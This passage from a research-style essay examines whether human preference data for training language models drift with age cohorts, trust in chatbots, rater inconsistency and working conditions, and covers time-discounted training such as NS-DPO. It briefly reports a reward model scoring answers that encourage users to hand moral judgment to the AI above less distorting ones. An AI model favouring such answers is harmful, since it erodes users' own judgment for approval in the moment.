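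Some studies, however, report growing acceptance of AI. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed a group of Chinese painters from 2022 to 2024 and found that their average rating of AI in creative work rose from 1.2 to 5.1 and then to 8.1. But they were professionals who had found uses for the tools, and the tools improved so much in those two years that the painters were rating a different product by 2024. Bickham and colleagues think that teenagers' discomfort is fading too, because 29% of their American respondents found chatbots creepy, compared with 35% in their own 2024 survey and 44% in another organisation's 2025 survey. That comparison is shaky because the 29% figure covers only people who had used a chatbot, and any earlier survey that included non-users would have found more discomfort for that reason alone.

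### Whom people believe

For preference data, the most important change would be in what evidence people require before they accept a claim. Raters who take unsourced answers on trust will train a reward model to give no weight to sources.

The most widely reported figure on trust comes from Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its *Digital news report 2026*, which draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Among people who use AI chatbots, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of non-users. This difference alone does not show that using chatbots makes people trust them.

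The same gap can arise when nobody's trust changes. In an invented population of 1,000 people, 200 trust chatbots for news and 800 don't. Those who trust them are about three times as likely to start using them, so 44 of the 200 and 56 of the 800 become users.

| | Trust chatbots | Don't trust them | Share who trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 44 | 56 | 44% |
| Non-users | 156 | 744 | 17% |

The table matches the survey's percentages, including its overall figure of 20%. One possible explanation for the gap is what statisticians call *selection*, in which people choose whether to use chatbots based on the same attitude that the researcher wants to explain. The Reuters Institute leans towards this explanation, noting that people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news, and that getting news from a chatbot is still a deliberate choice, unlike coming across it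 on social media. Some of the gap may still come from good experiences with chatbots, and a single survey cannot show how much each contributes.

Among people aged 18 to 24, 17% get news from chatbots, compared with 5% in the oldest group. If using chatbots makes people trust them more, young people would be developing a different standard of evidence. If people use chatbots because they already trust them, the age gap in use needs another explanation, such as young people's readiness to try new apps, which may fade as they get older.

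Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, examined how age and chatbot use each relate to trust in chatbots. In December 2025 they asked 2,002 British adults how far they trusted information from different sources on six topics. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic. With use held fixed, older people were slightly more likely to trust chatbots about elections, legal matters and health, with 12% to 14% higher odds for each decade of age. If 60% of 25-year-olds trust chatbots on one of these topics, the statistical model implies that 70% to 72% of 65-year-olds with similar chatbot use do too.

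This counts against the idea that young people are uniquely credulous about AI, but comparing regular users of different ages can make older people look more trusting than they are in general. A 65-year-old who uses chatbots every week is unusual for that age and probably an enthusiast. The sample was also unusual. Enock and Margetts recruited through an online research platform, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite.

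Respondents trusted chatbots less than experts and search engines on every topic but more than newspapers and television. Teenagers don't rely on chatbots alone either. When Bickham and colleagues asked where they would go to learn about a new topic outside school, American and French teenagers were more likely to name a search engine (71% in both countries) than a chatbot (47% and 50%). In France, 61% would ask a parent. In Brazil, search engines and chatbots tied at 76%.

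Half of the Brazilian teenagers said they often check a chatbot's claims against other sources, compared with only a quarter of the French. The Brazilians were also the heaviest users, so heavier use goes with more checking across these three countries. But three countries are too few to establish a pattern, and the French teenagers had received less teaching about AI, which might explain some of the difference. People also tend to overstate how carefully they check things. The survey included no adults, so it doesn't show whether teenagers check less than their parents do.

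Low rates of checking can also come from the way researchers count. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of everyone surveyed always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reported this under a heading saying that almost nobody clicks through. But only 9% of those surveyed used chatbots for news, so the rate among those users is around four in ten. The Decoder adds, from the institute's charts, that 44% of chatbot users who click do so to verify facts, a motive less common among people who come from search engines or social media.

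None of these questions directly measures how much evidence people require. Chatbots have become more accurate since 2022, so a person could trust them more in 2026 while demanding as much proof as before. To detect a change in that standard, researchers would need to show people of different ages the same claims, some true and some false, with and without sources, and see which ones they accept. Repeating this every few years with the same claims would show whether 15-year-olds were accepting weaker evidence than 15-year-olds had in earlier rounds.

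### Chatbot words in human speech

Language is a better record than opinion surveys because people leave traces of it without being asked. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". If people began to say these words more often in unscripted conversation, they had probably absorbed them, since a speaker can't paste in text from a chatbot.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) to April 2026, and it now covers 737,083 hours of podcasts that a classifier judged to be spontaneous speech. For each word, they calculated the share of each month's episodes that contained it. They then built a *synthetic control*, a mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to track the word closely over the six years before ChatGPT's release.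 After the release, the mix is used to estimate how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. If the estimate is that 2% of episodes will contain "delve" and 3% do, the excess is 50%.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was about 44% above its control, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. The excess was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues also found in a short experiment that people pick up a chatbot's words.

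Use of "delve" then fell. By the latest months it was 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample, while use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. Newer models use "delve" far less, and speakers may also have started to avoid the word because by 2024 it was notorious as a sign of AI writing. We can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

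A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), also found a rise. It compared word use before and after 2022 in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. Use of 20 AI-associated words rose by an average of about 23%, while use of 87 synonyms rose by about 3%, which chance could explain. Most of the individual words did not change significantly. "Delve" rose by 47%, but from so few uses that chance could explain the increase, and "crucial" and "realm", two other words associated with chatbots, became significantly rarer. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift or only joined a trend already under way. The synthetic controls of Yakura and colleagues are better suited to that question because they account for earlier trends. When the team tried false release dates before November 2022, they found no comparable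 rise.

Written text is much weaker evidence. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites and found that the use of 56 chatbot words had risen about 14% above trend. But no one can tell which answers a chatbot wrote, so the rise may reflect pasted text rather than a change in anyone's vocabulary. The scale is also modest. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the shift in scientific papers involved slightly over a thousand words, which come and go as new models replace old ones.

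These changes are period effects. Podcast hosts and their guests are mostly adults who had been speaking for decades, and they took up "delve" within 18 months and had dropped it two years later. Neither podcast study compared younger speakers with older ones, so they can't show whether teenagers absorb chatbot language more deeply. The speed of the reversal suggests that a rater who found "delve" elegant in 2023 might mark an answer down for it in 2026.

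The words may also have come from raters originally. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research on why models overuse them and concludes that neither the models' design nor their training text explains the overuse, but training on human feedback might. If so, a few dozen or a few hundred people liked a certain style, reward models learned to score it highly, chatbots spread it to hundreds of millions of users, and some of those users began to talk that way. There is good evidence for the last step, but the first is still an inference.

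### What people say they like and what they pick

Tastes in art and writing are harder to track because people's opinions of AI work differ so much from their choices. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, without knowing which were which. When asked for a favourite, people with the most negative opinion of AI art chose an AI picture 47% of the time, and those with the most positive opinion did so 60% of the time. The rate for random choices would have been 52%. People were also 22 percentage points more likely to believe that a human had made a picture when it was their own favourite.

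The same split appears in music. Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe of the University of Dayton found that 88% of people said they preferred human-made music, but within a minute of listening they rated a song as highly when it was labeled AI-made as when it was labeled human-made. They were still less willing to endorse the AI-labeled music to others.

This makes surveys of taste by age difficult to use, and their results also conflict. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports a survey by the entertainment-data company Luminate that measured listeners' net comfort with AI in music (the share comfortable minus the share uncomfortable). It fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, with an especially notable decline among the young. In a marketing survey of more than 14,000 people that Business Wire distributed, over a third of Gen Z said they would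 stop liking a song if they learned that AI had made it, compared with 15% of Gen X and Baby Boomers. Yet in an American poll that Malay Mail (2025) reported, Gen Z was the generation most receptive to music made entirely by AI. Some young people may be willing to listen to AI music but embarrassed to like it. All three surveys asked about attitudes to music described as AI-made, and none had people of different ages listen to music without that label.

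People often prefer AI writing to human writing. Readers in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) preferred the AI story to the human one in 67% of comparisons. Training in writing affects this preference, at least with ordinary prompting. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred human prose, while other college-educated readers thought the AI's was better written. After the researchers trained the AI further on particular authors' books, both groups favoured it, though the creative writing graduates did so less often (58% against 70%). Experience of AI seems to matter less than experience of writing. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) found that people who often use AI were no better than others at recognising an AI translation.

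Repeated blind comparisons would show whether a generation that reads mostly AI prose had come to prefer it or tire of it, a change that opinion surveys might miss. Petrova and colleagues' anonymous comparisons of chatbots are close to this method, but they cover only one point in time.

### Following the same people

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can do more than one-off surveys to separate cause from effect. Lonely people might turn to chatbots for company, or chatbots might make people lonelier, and a one-off survey would show the same association either way. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a study in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months.

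A panel can test each direction separately. Applied to trust in chatbots, a simple version of the method would use two equations:

later trust = a + b · (trust now) + c · (use now)

later use = d + e · (use now) + f · (trust now)

Among people who trust chatbots equally today, the coefficient c shows whether those who use them more will trust them more later. Among people who use chatbots equally today, f shows whether those who trust them more will use them more later. If selection alone produced the Reuters Institute's gap, f would be positive and c would be zero.

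The loneliness study's results depended on the measure used. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict any loss of connection. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

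The method is also less decisive than random assignment. Losing a job, for example, could make a person both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. Attitudes are also measured imperfectly, so two people who give the same answer about trust today may differ in how much they actually trust chatbots. If the more trusting one also uses them more, c will be positive even when use has no effect. Twelve months of adult data also can't show what happens to people who start as children. Despite these weaknesses, a panel like this one that began at age 10 and asked about standards of evidence would be far more informative than another survey of attitudes to AI.

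### Reading values from conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for changes in people's judgment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had Claude models classify the conversations using a privacy-preserving tool. One thing they looked for was *value judgment distortion potential*, which arises when someone hands moral judgments over to the AI. In a mild case, a user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a question of values. In a moderate case, the user treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking it whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically relies on the AI for moral judgment.

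Severe cases appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. When moderate cases and two related problems (distorted beliefs about reality and delegated personal decisions) were included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software.

These rates measure the potential for distortion. The researchers also searched for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no case of a distorted value judgment. This is weak reassurance, because the more fully someone adopts an AI's moral opinion, the less likely the transcript is to show it. Someone who sends a message that AI wrote may come back and complain that it didn't sound like them, but someone who has absorbed an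 AI's moral opinion will probably feel that it is their own, as did the people in the autocomplete experiments who misremembered their earlier views.

The classifier adds some uncertainty. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale this is a lenient test, since two people choosing levels at random would come that close 62.5% of the time. The larger problem is that Sharma and colleagues could read only single conversations. They had no record of what a user thought beforehand and no way to follow up with the same user a month later, so they couldn't distinguish a person whose values were shifting from one who had always asked others for moral advice.

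The same problem affects their evidence of change over time. In conversations that users submitted with feedback, moderate and severe cases of all three kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have begun to defer to AI more, which would be a period effect. But different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust the models more because the models improved. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right.

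In the same feedback, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential more often than to the average conversation. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more distorting of two answers higher. Developers record whether people approve of a conversation at the time, and people tend to approve of these ones, whatever the long-run effect on their values.

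## How stable raters are, and whether age or AI use predicts their ratings

Developers treat raters' choices as measurements, which are only useful if repeating them gives about the same result. If raters often contradict themselves within two weeks, part of any difference between preference data from 2025 and 2035 will be noise. In the American survey panels, most changes in people's answers were temporary departures from a settled disposition. Researchers have recently begun similar tests on the kinds of choices AI models are trained on.

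### The same kidney patients, up to ten times

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain, their past violent crimes and their time on the waiting list. Raters make a similar choice between two AI answers.

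Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished all five sessions judged each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the two patients to make the repeats hard to recognise. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. These participants are probably more consistent than average, because the requirements excluded people who were careless or bored.

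The study measured *response instability*, which is how often people answer the same question differently on different occasions. For example, someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a response instability of 20%. The average ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the comparison. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less so when the facts were evenly split.

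A rate of 20% is higher than it sounds. People who tossed a coin every time would not score 50%, because whichever patient came up more often would count as their usual answer. Over six to ten tosses, they would score 34% to 38% on average. Contradictions between two occasions are also more common than departures from the usual answer. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability f, independently each time, two of their answers will disagree with probability

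2f(1 − f)

This is 11% for a person with f = 0.06 and 32% for a person with f = 0.2.

### Why the answers changed

People were less stable on comparisons they found difficult, and those who took more facts into account were less stable overall. Longer deliberation was also associated with slightly more instability. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the link with difficulty even if a person's scores for the options never change. Under the model, people depart from their usual choice 12% of the time when two options' scores differ by 2, and 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

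To find out whether people's way of deciding had changed, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients, with a correction for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Low values indicate *model instability*, but they do not prove that a person's priorities changed. Sixty answers are few for estimating the weights of eight facts, so two models of a person whose priorities stayed the same will differ somewhat, and more so if the person answers erratically. This may largely explain why response stability and model stability were strongly correlated (0.65). Models also agreed less when the sessions were further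 apart, which is better evidence of real change because there is no obvious reason for estimation error to grow with the gap. However, that correlation was weak (−0.12).

Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median of each measure and looked at how their models developed.

| Answers to repeated questions | Session models | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more on the fact that mattered most to them |
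| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they began by weighing more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little: they kept weighing many facts |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept weighing many facts and changed the weights |

The group sizes do not show how common instability is, because a split at the median puts about half of any sample on each side. The evidence about the last group is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured changes in weights by adding up the differences between successive sessions. This total can only rise, and it would rise fastest for people who answered erratically, even if their priorities stayed the same.

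People who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired. A developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers cannot tell the two apart from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

Instability also made people harder to predict. A neural network that applied the Bradley-Terry rule to one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, but that model was less accurate for every group. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person doesn't give their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong that often.

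Unavoidable error should stay level over time, though. For the least stable group, the network's predictions got worse the more questions people had answered since the training data were collected, and this trend was clear in three of four tests. Something about these people's judgments therefore changed within two weeks, whether it was their moral views or only their attention.

### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

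Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers have put much effort into combining raters' preferences without first checking whether raters have any. They draw on two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. A *constructed preference* is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it can differ the next time they are asked. Unlike a non-attitude, it still carries some information about what the person cares about.

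Some participants in PRISM, the 2023 dataset, happened to score the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
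| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

Only one case in 44 looked like a genuine preference, and even that one may not be a change of mind, because two scores are too few to tell whether the second view would have lasted. The researchers left out repeated scores that were close together, so the percentages apply only to large contradictions and do not mean that 57% of PRISM's ratings are meaningless.

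The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgment. They counted a contradiction as a non-attitude if they could see no plausible basis for a preference, but the participant may have had one. PRISM showed people several models' opening answers side by side, so the same greeting could deserve a higher score when the answers beside it were worse.

Raters can also contradict themselves when a prompt is reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of prompts with the same meaning in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

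Ratings also depend on the question raters are asked. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, had 49 people rank the same four pieces of advice twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by likely benefit over the coming months. Advice written by a Reddit user and revised by an AI ranked highest for effectiveness, while advice written and revised by an AI ranked highest for likely benefit. The raters were answering different questions, so these results are consistent. But if a developer asks only which answer is "better", each rater has to decide what that means, and may decide differently the next day.

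Inconsistent raters can shift the overall results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency makes ratings more lenient. The scale may explain part of the link, because a rater who gives every dangerous prompt 100 can never be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a developer who started screening out inconsistent raters between two rounds of data collection could mistake the resulting change in ratings for a change in society's views on harm.

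### Working conditions that affect many raters at once

Raters' judgments could also shift together because the raters work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no data on raters. Most of the evidence that such work strains people comes from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers.

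Their arithmetic shows why a small shared shift could matter. If a share s of judgments come from raters in a changed state, and the change raises their chance of picking the comforting answer by δ, the overall share picking it rises by

s × δ

With s = 20% and δ = 15 points, the rise is 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. The Bradley-Terry score gap then rises from 0 to 0.12. Under the exact solution described earlier, with β = 0.1, a tuned model that was equally likely to give either answer becomes about 3.3 times as likely to give the comforting answer as the other.

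Hiring more people from the same workplaces would not remove this bias. It would also add less information than the headcount suggests, because people who share conditions tend to give similar answers. For groups of n raters whose answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for raters of AI answers.

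The proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how soon and how strongly its answers validate the user. It could detect a comforting style but not show that tired raters caused it, because a company may have wanted a warm chatbot. A direct test would follow individual raters as they see more distressing material, but only AI companies and their contractors have the necessary records. Without those records, outsiders comparing preference data from two different decades could mistake a change in working conditions for a generational change.

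### How noise hides drift

Ordinary random noise makes real differences between cohorts look smaller. Suppose that a share p of a cohort prefers answer A, and that each recorded choice is the opposite of the rater's real preference with probability f. The recorded share choosing A is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − 2f)p

If f is the same in two cohorts, the first term cancels when we subtract one share from the other, which leaves

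recorded gap = (1 − 2f) × true gap

With f = 0.1, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. The table gives the results for two cohorts, one in which 60% prefer A and one in which 50% do, at f = 0.1 and at the lowest and highest rates from the kidney study. The last column is the number of raters needed per cohort, with one judgment each, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

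| Chance of a flipped answer (f) | Recorded shares | Recorded gap | Raters needed per cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% and 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 0.06 | 58.8% and 50% | 8.8 points | 500 |
| 0.1 | 58% and 50% | 8 points | 605 |
| 0.2 | 56% and 50% | 6 points | 1,080 |

A larger sample makes it easier to detect the gap, but it doesn't correct its size. With f = 0.1, a million raters would give a very precise estimate of 8 points. To recover the true figure, a developer has to show some pairs twice and record how often raters contradict themselves. If this happens at a rate of d, then

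f = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

A contradiction rate of 18% gives f = 0.1, and dividing the recorded gap of 8 points by 0.8 gives the true gap of 10. The correction assumes that everyone has the same f and that flips are independent. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will look steadier than they are, so the correction will be too small.

Noise can also create a gap if one cohort answers less reliably than the other. Suppose that 80% of both cohorts prefer A, but f is 0.1 for the older cohort and 0.2 for the younger. The recorded shares are then 74% and 68%, and the 6-point difference is entirely due to noise. A similar gap could appear within one cohort if a developer moved to a platform where raters work faster and less carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the differences in raters' consistency, which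 is mildly reassuring. But they studied only 100 people, and older and younger cohorts could still differ in how carefully they read AI answers.

### Age differences in what raters prefer

Age divided raters more than politics or ethnicity did in the chatbot comparisons by Petrova and colleagues. People aged 55 and over also declared more ties than people aged 18 to 34 when asked for an overall winner (12.5% of comparisons against 9.7%). Ties on how well the chatbots reasoned and carried out the task rose with age from 32% to 39%, but all ages declared about as many ties on communication style. Preference data from older people, who are already scarce among raters, may therefore contain less information about which model is more capable.

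However, the participants chose their own topics, and the analysis adjusted for ethnicity and politics but not topic. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, the two groups could prefer different chatbots because some are better on health and others on technology. Petrova and colleagues also work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and benefits if developers believe they need carefully chosen samples.

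In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Everyone's material came from the same pool, which largely avoided the problem of topics. Raters aged 51 to 60 found the answers 40.6% less helpful than younger raters did. If this figure refers to odds, which is what this type of regression estimates, then an answer that half of the younger raters called helpful would be called helpful by about 37% of the older group. Age made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, stereotyping, sensitivity or emotional awareness, although each of these varied with gender, politics or ethnicity. The answers came from a small model without safety training, so the older group's lower helpfulness ratings may not carry over to the chatbots people use.

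Among professionals, age seems to matter less. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, asked 678 people, most of them in advertising and marketing, to compare campaign and brand ideas from 16 models. Age groups between 25 and 64 rated the models similarly. They had little room to disagree, because even the best model would beat the worst only 61% of the time. People of different ages may also have learned similar standards by working in the same profession.

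The youngest advertising raters, aged 18 to 24, seemed to have different favourites, but they supplied only 192 comparisons. Each comparison used two of the 16 models, so each model appeared about 24 times, and its win rate has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about the age group closest to having grown up with chatbots.

These results tentatively suggest that age matters more for how useful people find an answer than for how they react to its tone. Ali and colleagues found an age difference only in helpfulness, and *HumT DumT* found no age difference in how much people like a human-like tone. People need different things from a chatbot at 25 and at 55, so a difference in how useful they find its answers is at least as likely to be an age effect as a cohort effect.

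### Experience with AI

Using AI could change raters' standards at any age, which researchers can check by comparing frequent users with other people. In their main study, Kumar and colleagues recruited 161 teachers, counsellors, coaches and human resources staff. These raters read requests for help with self-discipline and scored four replies to each, two from Reddit users and two from OpenAI models, without knowing which were which. On average, they preferred the AI replies. Their prior use of language models made little difference to their scores on five of the six qualities. On the sixth, clarity, the effect was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, which was only just significant. Six separate tests at the 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

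This is weak evidence that AI use leaves taste unchanged. The analysis tested whether experienced users gave higher scores to human and AI replies overall. A preference for AI prose would raise their scores for AI replies relative to human ones, but the reported model had no term for that difference. A rater who had come to like AI replies more and human replies less could still give the same average score. Most participants also used language models at least occasionally, so there were few non-users for comparison.

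*HumT DumT* comes closer to the right test because it used choices between answers. Familiarity with language models did not predict how much PRISM participants liked a human-like tone. But tone is only one feature of an answer, and in 2023 even the most experienced participants had not used chatbots for long. Both results concern adults who started using AI after their tastes had largely formed.

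None of these studies had a later birth cohort rate the same pairs of answers. The later rounds of the kidney study and PRISM returned to the same people. Cohort drift in preference data is therefore still a prediction from other evidence, such as the long-running surveys.

### Which generation's values models resemble

Another approach is to give models survey questions and see which age group their answers resemble. Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, did this with six models from the GPT-3.5 period. They used the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust, and put each question to the models in eight different wordings. For each of 13 groups of questions, they reduced each model's answers, and those of six age groups in 62 countries, to three numbers. They then ranked the age groups by their distance from the model and measured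 whether the rank rose with age.

In the United States, the models were generally closer to younger people's values, except on some questions, such as those about happiness and wellbeing. This tendency was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria. On eight of the 13 subjects, telling ChatGPT to answer as an American of a particular age did not bring it closer to that age group. Ranks can exaggerate this tendency toward younger people's values, as they can exaggerate age gaps in chatbot rankings. On some questions, the model's answer was far from those of every age group.

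More recent models do not show a consistent lean towards the young. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people who answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They put each question to each model 20 times, took its most common answer, and scored its agreement with each person:

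agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, agreement is 0.6. Averaged across the ten models, agreement was lowest with the youngest and oldest generations. But this pattern came from averaging models that differed from one another, so whether young or old people find their values reflected depends mainly on which model they use. The differences between generations were small. The largest gap for any demographic trait was 0.05, between Muslims and Protestants, while Sweden and Bulgaria differed by 0.09.

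The two studies used different surveys, countries and measures, so they cannot show that models' values moved away from young people's between 2024 and 2026. The agreement score also favors answers near the middle of the scale, which are never far from anyone's answer and are closest to those of people who avoid extremes. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often chose the middle, so if one generation gives more moderate answers than another, these models will appear to share its values.

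Neither study shows whether a model's values came from its raters. The young contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers may have contributed to the lean that Liu and colleagues found, but so may the text that the models learned from, much of which young people probably wrote. To measure the raters' contribution, a developer could train one copy of a model on older raters' choices and another on younger raters' choices, then give both the same survey. Ali and colleagues ran this kind of experiment for gender, politics and ethnicity. They left out age because it had not affected ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, the two qualities they were training for.

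## Training methods for preferences that change over time

Ordinary preference training gives a choice from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. Keswani and colleagues note that most systems do not track how preferences change. Developers can account for these changes if their comparisons are dated. Most methods for doing so come from research on *bandits*, programs that repeatedly choose among options, such as videos to recommend, and learn from people's responses.

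### Four ways to treat old data

A *sliding window* uses only recent comparisons for training, such as those from the last 33 weeks. A *restart* discards all the data at set intervals and begins training again, which leaves very little to learn from just after each restart. *Discounting* keeps every comparison but gives older ones less weight. *Change detection* keeps every comparison at full weight until the model's predictions suddenly get worse, then drops the data from before the change.

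All of these methods trade off outdated data against noise. A short window reflects current preferences but contains few comparisons, so chance has more influence on the result. The best choice also depends on how preferences change. Change detection suits abrupt changes, but slow drift may never produce a noticeable jump in errors.

Discounting can do harm when preferences come and go. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who watch cartoons mainly at weekends. On a Saturday, last Saturday's choices are a better guide than Friday's, but discounting gives Friday's more weight. The paper's recommender instead divides the week into 35 periods and learns how preferences depend on the period. Cohort drift is the opposite case, because it happens over decades as younger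 people permanently replace those who die.

### Deriving NS-DPO

Son and colleagues apply discounting to language models in a method they call non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO). They first let an answer's score depend on time, which turns the Bradley-Terry rule into

p(a preferred to b at time t) = sigmoid(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, and t is the time step in which the rater chose. A step can be a day, a month or a year. This rule allows a different set of scores at every step, and that is far too many scores to estimate when a dataset may contain only one judgment of each pair.

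NS-DPO therefore estimates only the scores at the present time, T, and treats older comparisons as weaker evidence about them. A comparison from step t gets the weight γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. Those from the step before have a weight of γ, and so on back. The loss is

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log sigmoid(r(x, winner, T) − r(x, loser, T))

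The last step, as in DPO, is to express the scores through the trained model and the reference model, which gives

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log sigmoid(β · log[π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β · log[π(loser) / π_ref(loser)])

With γ = 1, NS-DPO is ordinary DPO. The weight is the only addition, so it needs about as much computation as DPO. But time affects only how much each comparison counts in training. The finished model does not take the current date into account, so it starts to become outdated as soon as training ends.

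Suppose that a dataset covers 100 time steps with equal numbers of comparisons, and that γ = 0.95. The weight halves about every 13.5 steps. To measure how much information weighted data contain, statisticians use the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 19.88² / 10.26 = 38.5, so the 100 weighted steps carry about as much information as 39 unweighted ones. In return, the average age of the data falls from 49.5 steps to 18.4.

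### How much drift the theory allows

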